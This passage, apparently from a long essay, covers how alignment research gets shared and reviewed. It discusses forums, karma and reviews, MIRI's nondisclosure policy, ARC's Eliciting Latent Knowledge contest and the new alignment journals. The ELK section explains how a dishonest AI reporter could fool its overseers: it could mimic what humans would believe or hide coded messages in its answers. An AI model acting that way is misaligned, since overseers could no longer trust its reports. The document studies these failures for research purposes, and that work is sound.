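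LaVictoire posted the preprint on LessWrong that June, with a list of 16 earlier posts by four people. The problem, the central idea and some checking had come from the threads, and the general theory came from the workshop. A version by LaVictoire and coauthors (2014) also went to an academic workshop.

Slepnev got less formal credit than this history might suggest. Barasz and colleagues say that Slepnev proved the central theorem first, and they reproduce the proof with permission. But Slepnev is not one of the paper's six authors, and its reference list includes an unpublished draft by Slepnev but none of the LessWrong posts. Someone counting citations would hardly notice the contribution.

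People have continued to work on the idea. *Intuitive cooperation* retells the proof as a story about a small town's tournament, for readers without a mathematics background. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* begins to adapt the proof to players who predict each other instead of proving things, and a later theorem covers programs with limited memory and speed. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host recalls a tournament in which many entrants just looked for a piece of text that meant "I will cooperate with you". He doubts this quite makes sense, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when a program cannot do much computation.

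The theorem's implications for rational behaviour are less settled. Barasz and colleagues say that it does not yet show that intelligent agents will cooperate, because perfectly reliable exchange of source code is so artificial. They also failed to find a sensible definition of the best program. Slepnev later argued that the growing collection of programs only illustrates the old difficulty that most games have no unique rational strategy. These disagreements are about interpretation, and people on either side can use the theorem.

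### The sharp left turn

No theorem was available to settle any part of a dispute that began in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted a "sharp left turn". He argued that AI systems will at some point start to work well in areas far from their training, including areas that allow them to reshape the world, as humans can and chimpanzees cannot. He expected the methods that had made the systems behave well to stop working then. Soares was not very happy with the post, but published it because he thought it was better than nothing.

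The usual argument for the prediction is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants. Humans then learned to do many things their ancestors never did, such as building rockets, but they also invented contraception. Their abilities carried over to new circumstances better than the goal evolution had selected for.

Quintin Pope replied on LessWrong in 2023 that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Evolution could act only on genes, while the knowledge needed to build rockets accumulated through culture, too quickly for evolution to respond. AI developers train the learning system directly and can correct what it learns during training. If that continues, we can infer little about AI from the sudden jump in human abilities. If future systems learn largely by themselves, by working out which ideas make sense, the comparison with humans becomes stronger.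 How advanced AI will learn is therefore one of the main points in dispute, and no such system exists yet for either side to examine.

Some of the discussion has been consolidated. A reference answer, *What is the "sharp left turn"?*, reduces the scenario to three claims: capabilities will generalise to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail as this happens, and people will be unable to intervene. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had set out the same claims in August 2022. Separating the claims lets critics accept the first, for example, and argue only about the third.

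Some supporters of the original idea do not think that such outlines capture it. *Sharp Left Turn* argues that the idea describes specific dynamics that could produce a highly capable system without producing an aligned one, beyond the observation that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and that people in the field have repeatedly missed this in Soares's post. It also calls Soares's post one of the most important LessWrong posts of 2022, even if the post failed to get its ideas across to its intended audience.

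Soares then posted an explanation of why other researchers' plans did not address the problem. This made the idea's practical importance clearer, but anyone who rejected the original argument had little reason to accept his assessments of the plans. Another contributor later reviewed the whole debate, set out the case for the analogy with evolution, then argued that the analogy was not a great one and proposed another. The threads improved the arguments on each side but did not produce a statement of the idea that both sides accept, or even one that all its supporters accept. A newcomer has to read at least five or six long posts to find out who disagrees with which version.

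### Participation, and what karma predicts

By its third anniversary in 2021, the Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments from several hundred researchers. Since it had at most about 100 members, most of these contributors must have got in through promotion or review. That is nearly two posts and more than eight comments a day, whereas the 34 people in the early survey had predicted about one post and three comments a day between them.

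For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a study of the wider field, Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected papers, forum posts and other writing on alignment. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. Researchers saved time by sharing ideas through many different media, but this made it hard for newcomers to get a clear view of the field. The study describes the field as it was before the public release of ChatGPT.

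High karma shows that readers liked a post when it appeared. LessWrong introduced a yearly Review to find out which posts still seem valuable later. Users nominate posts at least a year old, review them and then vote. In the first Review, which covered 2018, each voter had 500 points, and every additional vote for or against the same post used more points than the last. One voter used 465 points to give a single post a score of −30.

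The correlation between a post's karma and its score in that Review was 0.355. Excluding one post that voters had marked down heavily, apparently because of its author, raised the correlation to 0.425. Karma accounted for about 13 to 18 percent of the variation in Review scores. The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and much weaker above that. One reader suggested that very popular posts attract votes because they are already popular. A similar comparison of rankings on the Effective Altruism Forum found a correlation of 0.47, although it used an arbitrary rank for posts missing from one of the lists.

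These numbers probably understate how well karma separates good posts from bad ones, because most weak posts never get a nomination. But voters were more likely to have read posts with high karma, which would make the two scores agree more than they should. The Review is also an imperfect measure of quality. One of its organisers worried that people had ranked posts by prestige instead of by whether they were true and useful, as intended.

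RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, reported 339 nominated posts, up from 291 the year before. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists prizes of $50 to $200 for 31 reviews, totaling $2,900. It also introduces a page that sorts the top 50 posts from each of the first five Reviews by category. The page makes good posts easier to find, but readers still have to work out how the posts relate to each other.

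### Reviewing posts in depth

Most reviews on LessWrong are voluntary comments. In 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret, in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, tried something closer to academic peer review to see how it would work for alignment research. They asked readers to suggest posts. Those they chose included Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a thought experiment about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power, and Abram Demski's research agenda on learning human norms. The reviewers described each post's aim before assessing it, and published their reviews on the forum, where the author and everyone else could reply.

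Public reviews have an advantage over a journal's because readers can see the objections as well as the decision. But the trial depended on three people spending a lot of time on other people's posts, and it ended after a handful of reviews. One researcher, commenting on a separate proposal for more reviewing, doubted that an expanded LessWrong Review would help much, because typical commenters did not know the existing work well enough to engage with its details. One possible remedy is to pay qualified reviewers, which a new alignment journal has tried.

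### What a forum post is worth

Within the alignment community, posts can help a person's career. According to the guide, writing good posts on LessWrong is the best way for newcomers to become members. In 2015 Soares, then MIRI's new director, listed the number of Agent Foundations Forum posts among MIRI's measures of success, alongside papers and publications in prestigious venues.

A university hiring committee is unlikely to count forum posts in the same way. A post doesn't carry a journal's name, and few people outside the field know what 200 karma means. Slepnev's case shows that even sympathetic colleagues may cite a draft paper instead of the posts where the idea first appeared. A researcher who wants an academic job therefore has good reason to turn a successful post into a paper, which means writing up the same work twice. For someone outside academia, however, a forum post may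 be the only realistic way to get an expert's attention.

### MIRI's case for keeping research private

In November 2018, a few weeks after the Alignment Forum launched, Soares announced that MIRI would no longer publish most of its new research by default. Its researchers would release a result only if they decided that releasing it was likely to help.

MIRI kept some of its research private because it worried that some of its ideas might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to align it. It also wanted its researchers to think freely. If they expected to publish everything, they might avoid promising ideas that could prove dangerous, or spend too much time deciding what was safe to say. Privacy also saved them the work of explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders, so they could concentrate on understanding the problem. MIRI continued to publish much of its work on agent foundations,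 including *Embedded Agency*.

Critics of the policy pointed out that donors could not judge research they could not read, and that other researchers could not correct its mistakes, build on it or avoid repeating it. Gowers's argument for Polymath, that the right person can sometimes settle a question in minutes, also applies here, since that person might not work at MIRI.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research behind the policy had made too little progress and that it was looking for other approaches. By early 2024 it had made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. The research might have failed in public too, so its failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake. Outsiders also cannot tell whether MIRI kept anything dangerous from spreading. But failed attempts are useful to other researchers, as the open notebooks in chemistry showed, and people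 outside MIRI learned little from MIRI's failures.

The risk also depends on the idea. A better method for training AI systems could help someone build a dangerous one. A counterexample to a shutdown proposal is much less likely to do that, and it could save other people months of work. A policy that treated these ideas differently would keep most of the benefits of openness, although someone would have to judge the unclear cases.

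### Rules on AI-written posts

Language models have made it easy to produce something that looks like a thoughtful alignment post. The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's software, and all its posts also appear on LessWrong, so LessWrong's rules on AI writing affect it too.

The earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed people to include AI-written text in a labelled, collapsible section. Users who had help from AI with their writing were supposed to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, verify every claim, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice this amounted to a ban on AI writing, which moderators enforced fairly consistently for new users and very inconsistently for established ones.

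*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced this rule in early 2026. Authors must put AI-written text in a visibly different block that names the model. This includes human-written text that an AI substantially revised and AI-written text that a person edited. Authors don't need to label light editing by AI, or research done with its help, provided they write the final text. Software checks the unlabelled parts of each post for AI writing and automatically rejects posts that score too high, including those by established users. New users who submit mostly AI-written work are unlikely to get it approved even if they label it.

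The moderators' main reason is that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers may ask an author why they are so confident about a claim, and the conversation breaks down if the author never held that view and only accepted an AI's wording. This matters a lot in conceptual research, where a reader often has no experiment or proof to check and must find out what the author meant. One moderator was more concerned about readers' attention. Posting a paragraph implies that it is worth reading, and AI lets people imply this about text that nobody has thought about.

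Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule treated very different kinds of AI help alike. Nanda often dictates a draft, asks an AI system to turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. As he read the policy, several of his popular posts would have needed the label, which many readers would take as a sign of low quality. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and had scored zero on their detector. But they would not let authors vouch for their own text, because even experienced users had misjudged how much an AI had changed their meaning.

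Newcomers may find the rules harder to navigate. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member read through rejected posts to learn the site's standards and was surprised by how many the moderators had turned down as suspected AI writing. An unknown author with a good idea and an AI-polished draft now has to rewrite the draft before most alignment researchers will see it.

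## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest: proposals answered with counterexamples

A newcomer who posts an idea on an alignment forum may wait a long time for someone to find its flaw. In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then an organisation of two researchers, invited anyone to propose a solution to one problem, eliciting latent knowledge, and paid for the proposals that were hardest to refute.

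The eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) problem is how to get an AI system to report what it has worked out when people cannot check the answer themselves. It takes its name from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which explains it with a story about a diamond.

### The diamond in the vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes some camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, then carries them out.

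A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the footage still looks good. The predictor could predict this footage correctly only if its calculations somehow took the picture into account, but the owner would just see a diamond.

The obvious remedy is to add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them in words. Designers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stayed accurate in harder ones. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and reports that. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that instead.

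| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a convincing picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training can include only cases like the first two rows, because the people supplying the answers would get the third wrong. If they make a few mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter because it copies those mistakes.

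### Builder and breaker

ARC worked on the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the people reason.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that the training should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the training could produce instead.
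5. The builder may argue that the breaker's world is implausible, or that the training would produce the honest reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal. The breaker's world can be unlikely, but it must be one where the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question even though the predictor has the information to answer it correctly. This rule let Christiano and colleagues work without a formal definition of knowledge.

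After the breaker answered the training described above with the human simulator, the builder proposed having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would be penalized in training. The breaker replied with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It checks for all 100 weaknesses and passes the training, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

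The builder then proposed using AI assistants to teach people the physics, so that they could set harder tests. The breaker replied that training an AI system to predict something may take much less computation than training one that can explain it to people. ARC wanted a solution that added only slightly to the computation needed to train the system, and within that limit the assistants might never be able to explain everything the predictor had learned.

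The builder also tried penalising features that a human simulator would probably have. One was complexity: a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so the penalty might favour the honest reporter. The breaker imagined a predictor so large and so alien that translating its calculations would be more complicated than simulating a person. ARC found a counterexample to each of the five penalties it tried, although it called its case against one of them "very far from watertight".

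### Rules and prizes

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), listed the known counterexamples. To win $5,000, an entrant had to describe a training strategy that survived all of them. The strategy did not have to solve the problem, as long as any counterexample to it would require a new assumption. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could also earn money by refuting their own proposals with a new counterexample. They could submit a rough outline for a quick verdict, and ARC encouraged them to ask questions "no matter how 'dumb'".

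ARC gave $11,000 to four people who had made proposals before the contest began. It then evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC had received 197 proposals by the end. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. More than a quarter of the proposals therefore earned something, but none earned the $50,000.

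### One idea through three rounds

A human simulator gives the same answer whenever two situations look the same on camera, while an honest reporter can tell them apart, so some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers varied more. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among made-up stories that fit the footage. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries got an honourable mention.

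Others proposed rewarding answers for being useful. A second AI would read the reporter's answers and use them for some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. Made-up answers should not help it much. The breaker replied that the reporter could hide messages in its wording. "The diamond is there" might stand for one internal state and "Yes, it's still there" for another, whether or not the diamond was there. ARC thought that a reporter could nearly always do this in some way, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that this counterexample defeated.

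The stronger entries limited the reporter to a few possible answers and checked that its answers to different questions agreed. The breaker then had to find facts that no other answer would constrain, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A rule against irrelevant questions would exclude that example. However, if a person thinks someone might have tampered with the camera, the footage leaves many other facts open, including whether any tampering took place. A reporter might be able to encode its message in its answers about those facts.

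ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, so entries that forced the breaker to make it won prizes. ARC credited 16 individuals or teams with versions of the idea.

### A counterexample for each family

ARC sorted about 90 percent of the entries into families and published at least one counterexample for each family. One family relied on continuity, the idea that training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump between nearly identical events. In one example, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera while taking the diamond, and works twice as fast on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. An honest reporter would give almost the same answer for the last two attempts. A human simulator would report a theft every time until the screen became too fast to see, and then suddenly report that the diamond was safe.

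The table gives ARC's reply to this and to several other families.

| Strategy | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|
| Penalise answers that jump when the predictor's state barely changes | If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so honest answers jump too |
| Let the reporter read only a few of the predictor's internal values | Working out what people will believe may take fewer values than working out the truth |
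| Compress the predictor's state, keeping only what is needed to answer questions | The most efficient summary may describe what people would believe |
| Alter the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter can read the alteration as a coded instruction and invent a consistent story |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor may begin to reason in a new way, which is harder to translate than a person is to simulate |
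| Have the predictor pass some of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts | The predictor can describe an invented world containing a computer, so that the AI does the computer's calculation for it |

### What the prize money bought

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. Most of them explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how many people would arrive at the same ideas. Several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but its results post does not identify them.

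The contest was expensive as a search for new ideas alone, at an average of about $1,400 per proposal. But ARC had said in advance that a major purpose was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute, and it also hoped to find people to hire. One prizewinner, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC, although the contest may not have been the reason. Another entrant remembered weekend retreats devoted to ELK and persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on it. The friend went on to do alignment research at Anthropic.

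ARC did not say how much staff time it spent on the contest, but said it had too little time to correct mistakes in the judging. Entrants also spent a lot of time. One of them, a member of ARC's board, estimated spending 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000, which they could not accept.

The prize total was close to the $300,000 that Arbital raised from investors, but Arbital struggled to get pages written. ARC's entrants had a deadline and a definite problem, and they knew someone would read their proposals.

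Christiano had helped to run a more open-ended contest, the AI Alignment Prize, a few years earlier. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement* that the first round, at the end of 2017, drew more than 40 entries. They were so pleased that they gave the six winners $15,000 in total instead of the planned $5,000. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries over the four rounds, with 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners. It attributes the decline to the prize's lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time.

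ELK attracted about twice as many entries as those four rounds together, with more than five times the prize money. The money probably explains much of the difference. But entrants to the earlier prize chose their own topics, so an objection to one entry was unlikely to help another entrant. In the AI Alignment Awards of 2022 to 2023, entrants again worked on assigned problems, including the shutdown problem.

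### Shared objections, separate entrants

All entrants in the ELK contest started from the same vault and the same two reporters, so, unlike readers of the shutdown papers, they didn't have to translate between rival models. They could also test an idea against the published counterexamples before writing it up. If several people sent in similar proposals, the rules let ARC describe the idea in a public comment and refute it there. All later entrants then had to address that counterexample too.

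The proposals themselves were less accessible because entrants sent them to ARC as private documents, and the prizes gave entrants a reason to keep a good idea quiet until the deadline. Under Polymath's rule against going away to work alone, they would have discovered much of the duplication within days. Some duplication is informative because it suggests that the entrants had covered the obvious approaches, but fewer than 16 versions of one idea would have been enough to show that.

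ARC did not publish all the entries afterwards, though it encouraged people to post their own. Its summary consolidates the material well, and a newcomer can learn from it in an hour what took the entrants weeks to work out. But readers cannot easily check whether it represents a particular entry fairly, or find out what was in the 10% of entries it leaves out.

ARC was also both breaker and judge. In the original game the builder may reply, but a contestant who thought ARC's imaginary world was impossible could appeal to no one else, and ARC did not pay outside reviewers to check its verdicts. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of an entry's value.

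### Does one bad case sink a proposal?

The method rejects any proposal that fails in even one possible world. One entrant found this strange and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much each would reduce the chance of disaster. A training strategy that worked in nine realistic cases out of ten would be well worth having if nothing better existed.

Christiano and colleagues reply that a strategy that works on today's systems may fail as the systems become more capable, perhaps too quickly for anyone to replace it. Looking for the worst case also saves time, because researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to set up one experiment. They think the rejected strategies are still useful, since experimenters who know where a strategy would fail know what to watch for. They expected a practical attempt at ELK to use many of the ideas they had refuted.

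This is a good defence of using the method to search for a complete solution. It is less convincing for recording partial ones, because a developer who reads that a strategy has a counterexample still does not know how often the strategy would work. The results post contains some of this information. For example, ARC was unsure whether the counterexample to compressing the predictor's state was computationally feasible, and expected that in practice the best compressor would be honest in some places. Whether a proposal received a prize or an honourable mention also roughly indicates how much the breaker had to assume. It would have been useful to attach such an estimate to every counterexample.

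Another limitation is that both sides have to be able to recognise a failure. That is easy when the reporter says the diamond is safe but the diamond is gone. It would be much harder in the dispute between Thornley and Thorstad over what an agent is likely to care about, because Thornley could reply to any imagined world that real agents would not be like that. Christiano and colleagues expected ELK to become more debatable too once someone found a proposal with no blatant failures, which they said would be significant progress.

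### What later researchers used

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. No solution has appeared. After the contest, the Alignment Research Center published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence rather than developing one of the winning entries. The presumption is roughly the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until you find a reason to think otherwise, and the center described the problem of formalising it as central to its approach to ELK.

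*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes where that work has led. ARC now hopes to estimate from a model's internal structure how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if such failures are too rare to show up in any test. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. The plan still depends on information inside the model that its visible behaviour does not reveal, but it does not use a reporter to answer questions.

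Other groups have taken up the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits ARC with identifying it and begins a research project on it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, cite the 2021 report for an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise. They had AI systems work on alignment failures that benchmarks can measure, and the systems' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people.

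As far as their descriptions show, these later projects drew on the problem statement and not on the contest entries. This is only weak evidence that nobody used the entries, because most of the proposals were never collected in one public place and their ideas could easily have spread without citation.

### A contest with a computed score

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran another contest in 2026, in which a program did most of the judging. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asked for algorithms that take the weights of a random neural network and estimate its average output. A footnote described ARC's earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its agenda. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, ranked entries by their error and the computation they used. For the final phase, it advertised $80,000 for the best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic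 idea, which ARC would choose. Submissions for that phase closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

Computed scores removed most of the judgement calls, but contestants still had little reason to share their work. After the first phase, one contestant read all the public write-ups and sorted their findings by technique in *A technique census of Phase 1*. One write-up had counted 1,405 graded submissions, of which 864 had beaten its own, and almost none of them came with an explanation. The leaders had published nothing. *A technique census of Phase 1* concluded that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". Two teams had independently built the same set of 66,048 test directions, much as the ELK entrants had converged on the same proposals.

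The write-ups were valuable when they did appear. Several contestants had reported that a correction made their estimates worse. Another write-up traced some of these reports to a wrong sign in the standard formula. With the right sign, the correction improved the estimate about tenfold. The census included this finding and a suggestion that people recheck their earlier failures.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) meant its prize for ideas to draw out such explanations. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) told contestants that a technical write-up would greatly improve their chances. Contestants could use language models freely but had to say how much they had used them. If they had not checked a model's explanation of why their code worked, they had to label it as guesswork.

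### An AI system as the breaker

An AI system has also played the breaker against ARC itself. Averaging n random samples leaves an expected squared error proportional to 1/n, and the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that some method based on a network's internal structure could always do well enough to keep this running total finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one version of the conjecture, which makes the main version very likely false. They checked the counterexample in Lean.

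ARC had worked on the topic for about six months and was about to publish. Hilton and colleagues estimate that the work took around a person-year and call it a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since moved more effort to conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

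An AI breaker could save ELK researchers time as well, but Lean could not settle whether an imagined predictor is plausible or whether a reporter's answer is dishonest. Even with the formal conjecture, ARC's researchers had to study the counterexample before they were confident that it showed a fundamental obstacle rather than just exploiting a loophole in the wording. They have not written it up properly, because it mostly ended their interest in the topic, but a footnote has a short summary written by another AI model.

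## Reviewed proceedings and a journal for alignment research

A forum post can attract comments within hours, but few posts get a close reading from an expert. Academic reviewers are supposed to read the whole paper, though their reports can take months and many reviewers do not know the alignment literature.

In 2025 the organisers of the Proceedings of ILIAD, a new publication for alignment papers, described bad feeling between academics and alignment researchers. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, reinvent old ideas and ignore their strongest critics. Some alignment researchers think academics are slow and avoid the hard problems. The organisers saw a good deal of truth in both views. Slepnev's work on programs that cooperate supports the complaint about reinventing old ideas, because Slepnev did not know that Tennenholtz had published on the subject years before.

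Machine learning conferences review papers faster than most journals do. But the founders of the Alignment Journal, which opened in 2026, say these conferences favour short-term improvements in performance and that their reviewers are rushed. Workshops accept more unusual work, but a workshop paper does little for an academic career.

### An old argument about a journal

Years earlier, alignment researchers had argued on the Alignment Forum about founding a journal. The proposed journal would be free, name its reviewers, and publish their reports beside each paper. The proposer said the only real peer review of alignment work took place in private Google Docs, where other readers never saw it.

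Many of the objections were about prestige. One critic had heard safety researchers say that papers in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence were probably not worth reading. Another expected a new alignment journal to have no better reputation than that one, and pointed out that the big conferences were becoming friendlier to safety papers. This critic suggested waiting another year and a half to three years.

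Other people doubted that peer review produces much useful feedback. A physicist with a few published papers remembered only one helpful reviewer comment, which pointed out a typo in an equation. Another researcher said that reviewers mainly control quality, and that the most valuable comments, which suggest combining one person's idea with another's, tend to come up in conversation.

Some commenters wanted a textbook instead of a journal. The proposer replied that each approach to alignment would need different opening chapters, because the field had no agreed foundations. Another person recalled psychology textbooks that presented three incompatible theories of the same thing, with good evidence for each. A book like that would probably do more to consolidate alignment research than a journal, which publishes papers one at a time.

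### ILIAD and ODYSSEY

The 2021 trial of reviewing forum posts depended on three people's spare time. About 120 people attended ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, in Berkeley in August and September 2024. Its organisers spread the reviewing more widely by asking everyone who submitted a paper to review two others.

The organisers assigned these papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Gowers wanted Polymath to bring each question to the right person, which random assignment is unlikely to do. The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. They published nine papers more than eight months after the conference, called the delay "silly", and said that future issues should take two months at most.

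They were satisfied with the experiment all the same. They had worried most about whether enough people would submit papers, and enough did. They also thought the overall quality was good.

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organizers planned to post submissions publicly during review and let anyone send in an unsolicited report. They also offered reviewers $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a short public assessment that would appear beside the author's abstract.

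The organisers put the cost at about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the $100 for the abstract. An average of $300 implies that editors rated about half the paid reviews excellent.

It is hard to tell whether the money helped. By April 2026 the organisers had not yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of the scheme. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies after the conference, so the conference deadline may have motivated them more than the payment did. Authors and reviewers had very few arguments over the wording of the reviewer abstracts, although the organisers had expected them.

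### A permanent journal

ILIAD then helped launch the Alignment Journal. Its founders published their plans in April 2026 and later invited selected authors to submit papers. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could now submit. They now call the reviewer abstracts "review summaries".

The Alignment Journal's homepage that day showed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. One of them, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, discusses the limitations of 23 methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including a shutdown button. A paper like this could help newcomers to the shutdown problem, because existing lists of rival approaches rarely explain what is wrong with each one.

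The journal's editors plan to ask authors to suggest reviewers, though an editor will usually invite only one of the people suggested. Anyone can also volunteer on the homepage to review a paper, and the editor decides whether they know enough about the subject. The founders are also developing a tool that uses language models to suggest reviewers. Standard software identifies related papers largely by their citations, so it can miss two groups that study the same thing under different names and never cite each other. A language model might detect the connection and suggest a reviewer from the other group. For example, a reviewer from game theory could have told Slepnev about Tennenholtz's work.

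Under the April plan, reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper privately with its authors. The founders think people are more honest in private and junior reviewers need protection from senior authors. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default, and one reviewer writes the abstract. The authors do not have to agree with the abstract. They can ask for changes, and they can withdraw the paper if they cannot accept the final wording.

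Rejected papers get no reviewer abstract. If a reviewer finds a fatal counterexample to one, the plan allows the reviewer to post it elsewhere, but otherwise it stays in the private discussion, and someone else could spend months on the same idea. ARC handled this better in the ELK contest by publishing at least one counterexample for each family of failed proposals.

### What a review would earn

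The founders expected to pay between $500 and $2,000 for most reviews, and the Alignment Journal published a possible formula. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 for each page, excluding appendices. The editor would double this amount for an excellent review. The reviewer would also get $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

The table works this out for two reviews of a 20-page paper.

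| Part of the payment | Ordinary review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with the reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base: $100 + (20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | – | $500 |
| Speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Two ordinary reviews and one excellent one would cost $2,700, about three times the cost of reviewing an ODYSSEY paper. The founders consider an average of $3,000 reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce.

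Under this formula, an ordinary review that arrives three weeks early earns a $300 bonus, whatever the length of the paper. An excellent review that arrives on the deadline earns a bonus of $100 plus $20 a page, which is less than $300 for any paper under ten pages. Many conceptual arguments are short but take a long time to think through, so editors might want to pay for difficulty as well as length.

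The founders list other risks. Reviewers may dispute an editor's opinion of their work, and editors may be generous to their friends. Outsiders may see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some people cannot accept payment, including many government researchers and foreign students on certain visas. The founders intend to let these people direct the money to a charity, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive. If the payments do harm, the founders are prepared to change or drop them.

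### One paper and its reviewer abstract

The founders reprinted three of the reviewer abstracts from ODYSSEY. The most informative is Daniel Herrmann's, on Abram Demski's paper *Communication & Trust*. Demski asks when an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would want to rewrite itself to follow some other rule. An agent that follows UDT chooses in advance the best plan for responding to anything it might observe, then sticks to that plan.

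Demski's own abstract traces the history of this question and lists the mathematical tools the paper uses. Herrmann begins with the paper's definition of a "fair" decision problem, which the abstract does not mention. A fair problem rewards or penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. A problem that punished every agent using UDT would be unfair, and doing badly on it would not count against the theory. Herrmann thinks this definition may be the paper's more important contribution, because researchers who agreed on which problems were fair could use them to compare rival theories.

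He then explains the two theorems. The first is that in certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The second gives conditions under which this trust is justified, because the agent's belief that it will follow the advice is enough to make it do so.

Herrmann also warns that the notation is dense, the theorems rest on strong assumptions, and anyone hoping for surprising mathematics may be disappointed. He illustrates one assumption with two copies of an agent, one seeing red and the other green, which Demski's framework treats in the same way as a single agent that could see either colour. This suits UDT but is less natural for theories in which agents revise their beliefs after seeing something. The framework is therefore of limited use for deciding between UDT and those theories, as Demski largely acknowledges.

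If the editors had published only their decision to accept the paper, readers would not have learned from it that the definition might be useful on its own, or that the framework favours one side of a debate. If the editors had rejected the paper, people might have overlooked a definition that is useful even to someone who thinks the theorems assume too much. Thorstad's objection to Thornley's theorem is also about an assumption, but it required a separate paper, whereas Herrmann's caveats appear next to the work they concern.

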